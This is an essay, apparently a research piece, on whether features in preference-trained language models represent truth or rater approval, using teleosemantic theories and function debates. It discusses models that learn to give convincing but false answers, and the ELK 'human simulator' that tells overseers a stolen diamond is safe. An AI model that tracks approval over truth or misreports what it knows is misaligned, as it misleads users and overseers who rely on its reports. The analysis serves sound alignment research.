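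Whether a statement is true and whether a rater believes it do not depend on how it is phrased. Approval depends on the request and on the answer's tone, length and audience. A feature that represents approval should therefore give different readings for the same statement in a blunt answer and a tactful one, while a feature that represents truth should not.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move across its view. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but it will snap at a pellet too. The frog has misjudged the pellet if the signal in its visual system represents "fly", but not if the signal represents "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food. The frog's evolution doesn't obviously favour either reading, because its ancestors caught flies by snapping at small dark moving things.

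The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem, Fred Dretske's example of an ocean bacterium. The bacterium needs oxygen-free conditions, and tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it upwards to its death. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They indicate the oxygen-free sediment by indicating the field's direction, so selection for indicating either one was also selection for indicating the other.

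Preference training involves a longer chain of the same kind. The facts influence what raters believe, their beliefs influence which answers they choose, their choices shape the reward model, and the reward model's scores change the network. Training can favour a feature for tracking the facts only through all the later links. In this comparison, truth corresponds to the sediment and approval to the magnetic field.

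Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer things that its signal could represent instead. Developers similarly train models on several kinds of feedback, such as expert ratings, public votes and tests that run code. Each kind has its own errors, and truth is a large part of what they have in common. But the philosopher Barry Loewer objected that an animal's learning stops when it dies, so the list is fixed after all. A model's training stops too, so a feature could still represent whatever would satisfy at least one of the raters or tests used in training.

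Ratings are better evidence than the pond in one respect, because they include many cases where truth and approval differ, and these show what the process rewards. Swallowing a pellet doesn't nourish a frog or help it survive, but a model gets the full reward for a false answer that raters like. This reverses the comparison with the bacterium, since approval now corresponds to the food, and truth to the dark moving speck, which is only a sign that food is likely.

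### What four theories imply for a truth feature

For Ruth Millikan, what a representation represents depends on its consumers, the systems that use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it depends on how these consumers have historically relied on the match between the representation and its content to perform their own functions. The frog's consumer is its machinery for catching and digesting prey, which does its job only when the tongue brings back food, so for Millikan the signal represents food. The consumer of a truth feature is the later processing that turns a high reading for *p* into an answer asserting *p*. Under the ratings, this processing succeeded when raters liked the answer, even if it was false, and failed when they disliked it, even if it was true. If the consumer's function comes from the ratings, Millikan's theory suggests that the feature represents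 approval.

The result can change if the consumer is a person. Millikan allows for representations that one creature produces and another uses. A traveller who asks a chatbot which platform a train leaves from needs a true answer. If travellers rated the answers after trying to catch their trains, they would rate true answers more highly. A paid rater usually doesn't have to act on an answer, and so doesn't suffer if it is false.

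On David Papineau's theory, a representation's content also depends on how a system uses it, but specifically on what makes the resulting actions succeed. Roughly, a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desire behind the action. A customer avoiding queues and a thief avoiding witnesses can both act on the belief that a shop is empty, and both get what they want if it is empty. A language model may similarly use one truth feature to write code that must pass a test, to answer a rater, and to write dialogue for a character who is mistaken. Rater approval would not explain why the code passes. Truth helps with all three tasks, provided that other parts of the model supply whatever else each task requires. Papineau's theory therefore favours the view that the feature represents truth if it has many uses, and approval if its only use is to win ratings.

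On Karen Neander's producer-based theory, a signal's content depends on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, shade and movement and not to nutritional value, so on this theory its signal represents something small, dark and moving. In a language model, the earlier layers compute a truth feature's reading from the words so far. The raters' approval of an answer can't cause that reading, because they see the answer only after the model has written it. Past approval helped shape the layers, but food also helped shape the frog's visual system without being what the system responds to. The layers might have learned from text to respond to whether a claim is true or to whether people commonly believe it. They might also respond to something other than truth, rater belief or approval, such as confident wording.

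Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from the outcomes that a system's history has stabilized. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three processes that Shea thinks can stabilize an outcome: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces it. For example, frogs snap at little black flying things, and this behaviour stabilized because those things were usually flies, or nutritious. Catching a pellet therefore counts as a failure, and the frog's signal has whatever content explains how frogs succeed.

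To apply this account to ratings, we need to know why raters chose their answers. They often chose an answer to an easy question because they could tell it was true, but on hard questions they chose the false answer because it convinced them. Shea's account therefore seems to support the view that a feature represents truth where raters could detect falsehood, and rater belief or approval elsewhere.

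### Arguments that ratings connect features to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the most detailed case for truth. They set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, even if only through a long chain of causes, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who write about the world have interacted with it and their text reflects this. The second is harder, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. But they argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens.

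They illustrate this with a DPO example. Judges compare pairs of answers and consider only which one contains more truth and less falsehood. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help produce the preferred answers, so training selects these states because they carry that information, even if the model still makes some mistakes.

The example assumes that judges who try to pick the more truthful answer succeed. If the judges believe the Great Wall myth, trying to reward accuracy produces the same update as deliberately rewarding the myth. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the selected states enable a model to "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness", which could mean preferences for what is true or for what seems true to the judges. They restrict the claim to areas where the training emphasized factual accuracy, but the argument must also be restricted to areas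 where the judges could recognize accuracy.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion by applying Shea's account. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it for a few weeks. A base model that continued "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still succeed at its task of predicting likely text. Williams argues that the falsehood of a likely continuation makes no difference in pretraining. RLHF, by contrast, selects against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. Truth then helps cause the model's dispositions, and producing true answers can become one of its tasks.

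But ratings can fail Williams's test just as pretraining can. If developers collected ratings during those few weeks, most raters would reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków", and the falsehood of "Warsaw" would not affect the training. An answer's falsehood can cause a low rating only if it affects what raters notice or believe. Williams's argument therefore works only for mistakes that raters catch, which on Hosking and colleagues' figures would leave out most factual errors, at least for crowdworkers.

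Williams also proposes an experiment to test which structure a model relies on. Researchers would adjust its activations to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the pairs of names that occur together most often, such as Australia and Sydney, and see which adjustment improved the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two language models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing towards them helped only a little. The study did not test adjustments towards a rival structure.

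Researchers could extend the experiment to a third structure, the raters' beliefs, but they would first have to decide what counts as good performance. Williams would judge a model trained with RLHF by whether its answers are true. If researchers judged it by approval instead, an adjustment towards the raters' misconceptions might count as an improvement. The experiment can show what information a model uses, but not which standard of success applies to it.

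Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, raises a different doubt about the argument from ratings. Grindrod argues that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and not the reason language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model has meaningful states. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate matters, so even a procedure that adds little to a model's abilities can introduce a new standard of correctness. This reply supports the approval reading as much as the truth reading, because if a short period of ratings can make accuracy the standard for a feature, it can presumably do the same for approval.

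Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network that by coincidence has exactly the same weights as a trained one. They hold that its internal states would represent nothing, because no selection process gave them functions. By similar reasoning, two models with identical weights could differ in content if fact-checkers had rated one and people who rewarded confidence had rated the other, and both groups happened to make the same choices. The models' activations would not reveal the difference. If content depends on history in this way, a truth probe can provide evidence about a feature's content, but researchers also need to know why the raters chose as they did.

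### Arguments for rater belief and approval

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a different conclusion from the same family of theories. It argues that features in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of model outputs.

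Ratings give some support to this view. They change when raters' beliefs change, even if the facts don't, and they stay the same when a fact changes without the raters hearing of it, as in the Kraków example. Facts affect ratings mainly by affecting beliefs, so once we know what a rater believes, knowing the truth as well helps us little in predicting which answer the rater will choose.

The same reasoning also favours approval over belief. Once we know which answer a rater chose, the rater's belief gives us no further information about the effect on training. Raters chose the treaty answer without believing it and rejected the business-plan answer although they believed it. The reasoning could continue from approval to the reward model's score, and from the score to the change in the network's weights, but nobody thinks that a truth feature represents a change in weights. If closeness to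 the reward determined what a signal represents, the frog's signal would represent something in the frog's digestion rather than a fly. An argument for belief must therefore explain why the feature represents belief rather than one of the later steps. One possible reason is that raters' beliefs explain most of their choices, but Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered the scores raters gave much more than factual errors did.

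Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, questions whether ratings give a model its own connection to the world. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, so the world its signals represent also selects them. A rater, by contrast, compares text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu grants that this is real selection and that raters apply real-world standards such as factual accuracy. But the connection to the world is the raters', and the model has it only through them, so training selects for text that satisfies them.

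Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon use words such as "outside" and "heavy" differently, because stepping outside is now lethal and gravity is weaker. The model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. This shows that the model depends on people for information about the world, but not that its states are only about people. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, most of us depend on others for what we know about quarks and ancient cities, and we can still think about the quarks themselves. They grant that language models differ from us in depending on others for everything. Settlers who rated the model's answers would also soon correct its advice about fresh air, but their ratings would be less useful for a fact about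 Mars that they had got wrong themselves.

Two other accounts describe a model's task in terms close to approval. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), argues that prompting a base model amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, and that after preference training it amounts to asking which likely words users and raters would approve of. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed, rather than representing the world directly. On Ruyant's view, the makers decide what belongs to the class, so an answer could be inappropriate even if the raters liked it. Both accounts concern the whole model, and a model whose task is to produce approved text might still contain a part whose task is to track truth.

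Perhaps none of the three candidates is exactly right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in the same post that the contents of models' states may be partly or fully "alien". A model might track properties of the world that matter for its reward but match no human concept. For instance, a feature might represent a combination of how well sources support a claim and how safe the claim is to make, if that combination predicted the reward better than truth or approval alone.

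### Raters as thermometers

Someone who thinks the feature represents truth can reply that the raters are only instruments for detecting it. Suppose a factory adjusts each new thermostat until it agrees with a reference thermometer. The thermostat seems to represent the temperature rather than the thermometer's reading, because the factory uses the thermometer to find out the temperature, and the thermostat later controls rooms the thermometer has never been in. In the same way, a feature that training adjusts to fit raters' judgements could represent the truth they are trying to judge.

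Whether raters are instruments of this kind depends partly on what developers ask of them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community believes, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive.

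A rater's choice can measure truth only when the rater is giving evidence about facts. If developers wanted to know what the community believes, the Great Wall raters gave them accurate evidence. If developers instead gave the raters authority to decide which answer is better, the raters' choice isn't a measurement, so it can't be a mistaken one. Coyne notes that simply asking raters which answer they prefer fits this role of authority and need not be a request for evidence.

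Even when developers do want evidence about facts, the reply depends on the kind of error the instrument makes. Let *t* be the temperature, and let the thermometer's reading be

r = *t* + b(*s*) + e

Here *e* is random error that averages zero, and b(*s*) is an error that depends on some circumstance *s*, such as whether the sun is shining on the thermometer. Suppose the factory tries many thermostat designs and keeps the one that best predicts *r*.

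If the thermometer makes only random errors, b(*s*) is zero and the best prediction is *t* itself. No design can beat one that tracks the temperature, so the reply succeeds. If the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the best design tracks the temperature on a scale that is off by 2 degrees. This design also predicts the thermometer's reading perfectly, so its match with the thermometer doesn't determine whether it represents the temperature or the reading. We would naturally call it a miscalibrated thermostat, which still represents temperature, because we know what the factory wanted. Whether a designer's intentions can determine a device's function is a separate question.

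Now suppose the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high in sunlight and is correct in shade, and that the factory runs 30 percent of its trials in sunlight. A thermostat that senses only temperature does best by adding 1.5 degrees everywhere, which puts it 3.5 degrees below the thermometer in the sun and 1.5 degrees above it in the shade. A design with a light sensor can add 5 degrees in the sun and nothing in the shade, so it matches the thermometer apart from random error. The factory will keep the light sensor, whose only use is to reproduce the thermometer's mistakes. In a sunny room at 17 degrees, this thermostat behaves as if the temperature were 22 and leaves the heating off.

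The reply fails for this thermostat as a whole, because tracking temperature doesn't explain why it has a light sensor. Preference training offers many similar cues, such as whether a request is about a subject people often get wrong and how confident a draft answer sounds. In the earlier worked example, a model that used such cues to track approval won 6 percentage points more of its comparisons than one that always told the truth.

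An error has this effect only if the model can detect what the error depends on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference, and proposes that raters' judgements may instead shift systematically with their state. That state could depend on what they have just read, how long they have worked and how heavy their workload is. Preference datasets usually contain the requests, the answers, the raters' choices and often the times, but not these conditions, so a model can't use a rater's tiredness as a cue unless something in the request reveals it. If tired raters only choose more carelessly, their errors are effectively random and the reply still succeeds. If they favour simple, agreeable answers, the model can learn the average bias without knowing which raters were tired.

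The reply fails for the sun-correcting thermostat as a whole, but it still works for the temperature sensor inside it. Adding 5 degrees in the sun gives the thermometer's reading only if the starting figure is the real temperature. If the factory swapped in a sensor that already reproduced the thermometer's mistakes, the device would add the 5 degrees twice. A language model could likewise predict approval by combining a truth feature with information about raters' misconceptions. Williams describes a similar arrangement in a base model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then move its answer away from the truth.

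A model that worked in this way would have the task of winning approval, but its truth feature would still represent truth, because the later corrections would depend on it. This is rerouting, and it is why the accounts of Shanahan and Ruyant don't settle what a truth feature represents, even if they are right about what whole models do. A model could instead have a single feature that tracks approval directly, and the ratings alone don't determine which arrangement training will produce.

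### The direct translator and the human simulator

Alignment researchers met the same problem in a more practical form. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this well it has learned a great deal about what happens in the vault. To find out whether the diamond is safe, the developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They train it on situations in which people can work out the right answer.

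Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has learned about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers as long as the person is right. But if a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

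The direct translator's answers track truth, and the human simulator's answers track the raters' beliefs. If the training data includes a question that the raters got wrong, the human simulator fits the data better. Removing every such question would only make the two fit equally well, just as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" pick out the same things in a pond where only flies are small and dark. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask which reporter is more likely to result from training. Simulating a person might be simpler than translating if the predictor organizes its knowledge very differently from people. But working out what a person would conclude may take more computation than reading off a known fact, so a penalty on computation could favour the direct translator. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they looked for a conceivable case in which each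 such remedy would fail. They did not try to estimate how often training would actually produce a human simulator.

Their problem concerns behaviour in new situations, whereas the philosophers ask what would count as an error. In the case of the thief's picture, a theory of content can classify the human simulator's "safe" as a false report about the diamond or as a correct report about what people would believe, but the developers would lose the diamond under either classification.

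In the vault example, the human simulator is a case of rerouting, because the developers train the reporter on people's answers and leave the predictor unchanged. The predictor still contains the information that the diamond is gone, so a good enough probe could in principle recover it. A chatbot isn't divided into a predictor and a reporter, so the same ratings can adjust both the layers that compute a truth feature and the layers that use it. Preference training could therefore produce a human simulator and also alter the knowledge that a direct translator would need.

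## Whether later training can replace a function a feature already has

If a truth feature lasted through pretraining because tracking truth helped to predict text, then tracking truth was its original function. Preference training comes later and is much shorter, so a selection theory needs a way to combine the feature's history from both stages. Biologists face the same problem, because many traits evolved for one use and now have another.

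### How functions change in biology

In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term *exaptation* for a useful trait that did not evolve for its present use. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any animal fly. Gould and Vrba used "function" only for what a trait evolved to do, and called the benefits of an exaptation "effects". By their definitions, the first feathers that helped with flight had insulation as their function and lift as an effect. If selection later reshaped feathers for flight, the new shape would have flight as its function.

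Traits can also lose a function. An emu's vestigial wings descend from forelimbs that helped its ancestors fly, but emus don't fly. If function depended on a trait's whole history, the wings would still be for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith avoid this result with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "modern history" theories, on which only recent selection determines function. A trait need not have changed recently to have a function, because selection also maintains traits by weeding out harmful mutations. If no such mutations arise for a time, selection has nothing to weed out, and for that case Peter Schwartz suggested in 1999 that a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

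These views differ on a truth feature that a model's later layers start using to win approval. At first the feature is an exaptation, because only its use has changed. If the ratings then change which statements get a high reading, the feature can acquire a new function on both Gould and Vrba's view and the modern-history view. If the ratings only preserve the feature, because it is already good at winning approval, it acquires a new function on the modern-history view, but on Gould and Vrba's view it still has only a useful effect.

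On the modern-history view, a short recent period of selection counts for more than a long earlier one, so long pretraining doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its old function. But "recent" is vague even in biology, and no one has worked out how many training steps it would cover in a language model.

In a lineage of animals, a useless trait tends to decay as mutations accumulate, but a network's weights stay the same unless training changes them, so a feature can survive preference training even if it doesn't help the model earn better ratings. Something like maintenance occurs when updates made for other purposes damage a feature and later updates repair it. Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a connection fades unless it stays useful. Where neither happens, under Schwartz's suggestion, the feature could keep the function of tracking truth as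 long as tracking truth was still useful to the model. A feature that the rest of the model no longer used would be vestigial, even if a truth probe could still read it perfectly.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

All of this assumes that training is a kind of selection. Language models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the training score would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the score. Unlike natural selection, which sorts a population of organisms that differ by chance, gradient descent adjusts a single network, and no rival networks die out.

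*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is still close enough to selection, because it tends to keep the arrangements of weights that reduce error. It grants that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but holds that this doesn't matter, since both processes create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This gives the whole model a standard of success. But a selection theory also requires that a part persist because of its own effects, and a model could in principle improve while keeping parts that contributed nothing.

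A simple case shows that gradient descent can meet this requirement. Suppose a model either affirms or denies a statement. Let *f* be the truth feature's reading, 1 for true and −1 for false, and let *w* be the strength of its connection to the affirming answer. The model affirms with probability

*p* = σ(*w* · *f* + *c*)

where *c* is the influence of everything else in the network. If *d* is the reward for affirming minus the reward for denying, training on the average reward changes *w* in proportion to

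*p*(1 − *p*) · *f* · *d*

Training strengthens the connection on statements where the feature's reading favours the better-rewarded answer, and weakens it where the reading favours the other one. If *f* were 0, the feature would have no influence on the answer and *w* would not change. Training therefore keeps or strengthens the connection because of what the feature does, even though there is only one network.

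Justin Garson's theory of function covers cases of this kind. On this theory, an activity is a trait's function if it helped the trait to be copied more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections, and Garson holds that this can give them new functions. Trial and error can do the same, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. Preference training resembles the infant's case, because the model produces various answers and the ones raters like become more frequent.

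The main objection to Garson's theory is that it assigns functions to things that don't have them. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Critics then described rocks that grind against each other in a rockfall or a rock tumbler. Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's chances by using common resources, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify, because they damage one another but don't share anything that helps them last.

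A trained network seems to pass this test in two ways. The possible answers to a request share a fixed total of probability, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Internal features share the error that training still has to correct. If a truth feature already makes the model give the approved answer with a probability *p* close to 1, then *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and little error remains to strengthen a rival feature that tracks approval. Training strengthens that feature mostly in discriminating cases, where the truth feature leads to an answer that is wrong by the raters' standard. The features therefore compete for a common resource, although whether they count as individuals of the same type is open to dispute.

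Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, thinks only things that reproduce can get functions directly from selection. A synapse can still derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, if the mechanism's function is to produce such synapses. A truth feature might likewise derive its function from the training procedure. Developers copy and reuse training procedures that give them the models they want, so the feature's function would depend on whether developers keep using ratings because ratings make models more accurate or more popular.

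Nicholas Shea's theory doesn't require a population, since learning from feedback is one of the processes that can stabilize an outcome. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain how he applies this to Swampman, Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person. Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they can acquire it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. A truth feature after pretraining differs from these states because it plausibly has content already, so the ratings would have to change or add to that content.

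### What re-functioning would require

If training can give functions to features, preference training re-functions a truth feature when four conditions hold:

1. The feature helped to produce answers that raters judged.
2. Some of those answers were to questions where the true answer and the approved answer differed.
3. The reward changed or preserved the feature because of its effect in those discriminating cases.
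4. This history outweighs the earlier one, in which the feature lasted because it tracked truth.

A feature that a probe can read may not even contribute to the model's answers, as Ying and colleagues' results suggest for their most general truth direction. If a feature has no effect on answers, ratings can't select it for that effect.

Without discriminating cases, in which truth and approval diverge, tracking either one earns the same reward. For training to replace a truth feature's function, these cases must also cause the change in the feature. Preference training alters many weights at once, and a new tone or format might shift the feature's readings as a side effect. To rule this out, researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings that differ only in the discriminating cases, with one set of raters approving the myths and the other approving the truth. If the feature came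 out the same in both copies, its effect in those cases would not explain its present form.

As a counterpart to the formula for the connection, a small increase in the feature's reading, *f*, changes the average reward in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) · *w* · *d*. Suppose a model's truth feature correctly gives the Great Wall sentence a reading of −1, and *w* is positive. The raters reward affirming the sentence, so *d* is positive too. The average reward would therefore rise if the sentence's reading increased, which would be a step towards re-functioning, or if the connection from the feature to the answer weakened, which would be a step towards rerouting. The more heavily the model relies on the feature, the larger *w* is and the more a small increase in the reading raises the average reward.

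Training can't directly set a feature's reading for one sentence, because earlier layers compute that reading with weights they also use for many other sentences. Changing those weights to fit one myth may make the readings for related truths wrong, and training on ratings of those truths would then tend to undo the change. A change that fitted many of the raters' misconceptions at once would be less likely to be undone. It would also be better evidence that the feature's function had been replaced, since a changed reading for a single sentence could just be a mistake.

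### How to weigh an earlier function against a later one

The worked example with easy and hard questions shows how the balance could change within a single round of training. Raters preferred the true answer 90 percent of the time on the easy questions, which made up 70 percent of the set, and 40 percent of the time on the hard ones. The reward for the true answer is therefore higher than for the false one by ln 9, or about 2.2, on easy questions, and lower by about 0.4 on hard ones. If the truth feature classifies every statement correctly and the model begins by answering truthfully 60 percent of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for every question. The average pressure on the connection is then 0.7 × 0.24 × 2.2 = 0.37 upwards from the easy questions and 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.03 downwards from the hard ones. Training therefore strengthens the connection, almost entirely because of questions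 on which truth and approval agree.

If the model has learned to answer the easy questions truthfully 99.9 percent of the time but still answers the hard ones truthfully 60 percent of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) for the easy questions has fallen to 0.001 and their upward pressure to about 0.0015. The downward pressure from the hard questions is still 0.03, about 19 times as strong. So if "recent" means the last part of training, the discriminating cases may dominate recent history even though they are a minority of the questions. This calculation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the pressure favours using the feature less as well as changing it.

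Another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg, divides a lineage of traits wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. A trait has the function of producing that effect only if selection for that effect took place in the trait's own segment. The successive versions of a feature during training are roughly equivalent to a lineage. Selection for tracking approval could start when preference training does, but selection for tracking truth need not stop then, because tests that run code still reward it, and so do raters when they can recognize a true answer. On this approach, the feature may acquire a second function and keep its first.

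Garson accepts that one trait can have two conflicting functions. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg considers this a fault in the theory, but Garson finds it an interesting consequence. In an addict, the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Older versions of selection theory also allow conflicts, because selection can favour sexual aggression in individual water striders even though groups containing aggressive males do worse. If a truth feature had both functions, giving the Great Wall sentence a high reading would fail at tracking truth but succeed at tracking rater approval. Garson also notes that populations can be more or less closely connected, which may make functions a matter of degree. If so, preference training might gradually weaken an old function instead of replacing it.

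### What the penalty and mixed-in text preserve

Preference training penalizes moving away from the starting model, so that model's answers keep some influence, especially where it was confident. In the worked example with β = 3, ratings on the hard questions made a model that had been 60 percent truthful usually answer falsely, but a model that had been 99 percent truthful fell only to about 97 percent. This comparison shows which training stage influences the answers more. It doesn't show whether a feature's function changed, because the function and the answers could change independently.

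The penalty also helps to maintain the feature during preference training. If an update damaged a truth feature and so changed the model's answers to many unrelated questions, the penalty would rise and training would tend to repair the damage. But the penalty compares the model's output probabilities with the starting model's, whether or not the starting model's answers were true, so it doesn't directly select for truth. According to the leading theory, which Garson discusses, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. A breeder who kept only the zebras that matched an old photograph would also preserve the stripes, but not because they deter flies. Similarly, the penalty preserves a truth feature because the feature helps reproduce the starting model's answers. Whether this maintains the feature's original function depends on whether a theory of function counts selection for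 matching the original as selection for what made the original useful.

Some developers avoid this difficulty by mixing ordinary text prediction into preference training. OpenAI did so for some versions of InstructGPT, because training on ratings alone had made the model worse at certain other tasks. The quantity to maximize then has three parts:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model + γ × success at predicting text

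The constant γ sets the weight of text prediction. When training includes this term, the process that first favoured the feature continues alongside training on the ratings. If tracking truth still helps to predict the text, then even on a modern-history theory, the feature has recently been selected for tracking truth. The feature could still acquire the additional function of tracking approval, but the argument that its old function has lapsed is much weaker.

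### When only the use of a feature changes

Training on ratings might instead leave the feature's readings unchanged and alter only the later layers that use them. This could affect the feature's content if content depends on a representation's consumer, as Ruth Millikan holds, but not if it depends on the producer, as Neander holds.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to illustrate the difference. These colour-blind creatures acquire a mutation that produces a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way". On a producer-based theory, it means "red", since that is what the kimu's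 visual system responds to. Pietroski thinks the kimu's behaviour supports "red", because they would eagerly run into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the state a surprising content, but replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

Suppose preference training leaves a truth feature's activations unchanged, and the later layers simply turn a high activation into an affirmative answer. Suppose also that the ratings have given those layers the new function of winning approval, so they succeed when high activation goes with approval. Under a consumer-based theory, the feature's content may then change to "raters would approve of this", even though its activations have not changed. Under a producer-based theory, the content stays the same, because the earlier layers still respond to the same properties of statements.

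The theories can give the same answer about some changes of use. Later layers that adjust for the raters' misconceptions need accurate readings to start from, like the sun-correcting thermostat, so the feature can represent truth on both kinds of theory. The later layers, which are the feature's consumer, also used it to predict text during pretraining. A consumer-based theory that gives the feature new content must therefore also explain why the ratings outweigh that history.

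### Functions that come from designers and users

Disputes about which period of training determines a feature's function would matter less if functions did not come from training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that AI systems are artifacts whose functions come partly from human intentions. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only text prediction.

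Internal features pose a difficulty for this view, because no engineer designed them. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque neural networks lack functions based on intentions, since engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. According to the paper, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because that is how they contributed to the intended result. By the same reasoning, the function of a model's component is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function.

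So if people deploy the Great Wall model to inform its users, its truth feature can keep the function of tracking truth regardless of how raters scored its answers, and a high reading for the myth would be an error. Unlike Cummins's account of function, this account allows parts to malfunction, because the system has a task it is supposed to perform. The paper also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than historical ones, since researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs its present tasks and why it fails at them.

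A feature's use in deployment can give it a truth function only if the feature normally helps inform people by tracking truth. If preference training had changed the feature so thoroughly that it no longer did this, its errors would not count as failures of that function, and the system might simply lack a working truth feature. The deployment function determines what counts as a failure, but to predict where failures will occur, developers also need to know which mistakes the ratings rewarded during training.

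Garson raises a more general worry about basing a theory of content on functions that depend on minds. Such a theory is circular if it explains what thoughts are about by appeal to functions, and then explains functions by appeal to what people intend. A defender of deployment functions can answer that the theory covers only AI systems and takes the content of human intentions as given, but then it could not also explain human thought. Selection by raters avoids the circle in a different way, since Garson allows minds to take part in the selection that creates a function, as long as the function depends on the history of selection and not on what anyone now wants the trait to do.

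Deployment also gives a feature the function of tracking truth only if the people behind the system want true answers. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to maximize user satisfaction, which it measures by the ratings users give right after each answer. If a feature helps raise those ratings by tracking what users will accept, then that is its function, and its high reading for the Great Wall myth is correct. If another company used a model with the same weights to teach geography, the same reading would be a mistake.

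Many of the satisfied users presumably asked about the Great Wall to find out whether it is visible. By the paper's definition, their using the chatbot to get information also gives it the function of informing them. The system then has two functions that conflict in discriminating cases, and the definition doesn't rank designers above users. Even the company's goal need not make approval the function of every part of the system. If the model pleases users by working out the truth and then adjusting its answer to their misconceptions, its truth feature contributes to their satisfaction by tracking truth.

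## Evidence that answers become more convincing without becoming more correct

Ratings can give a truth feature the function of tracking approval only if they reward convincing answers over correct ones in actual training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on ordinary kinds of feedback, then asked people to judge the models' answers under time pressure. Approval rose, while correctness hardly changed. Another team later repeated part of the training after correcting what they saw as faults in it, and correctness rose a great deal.

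### How training made wrong answers convincing

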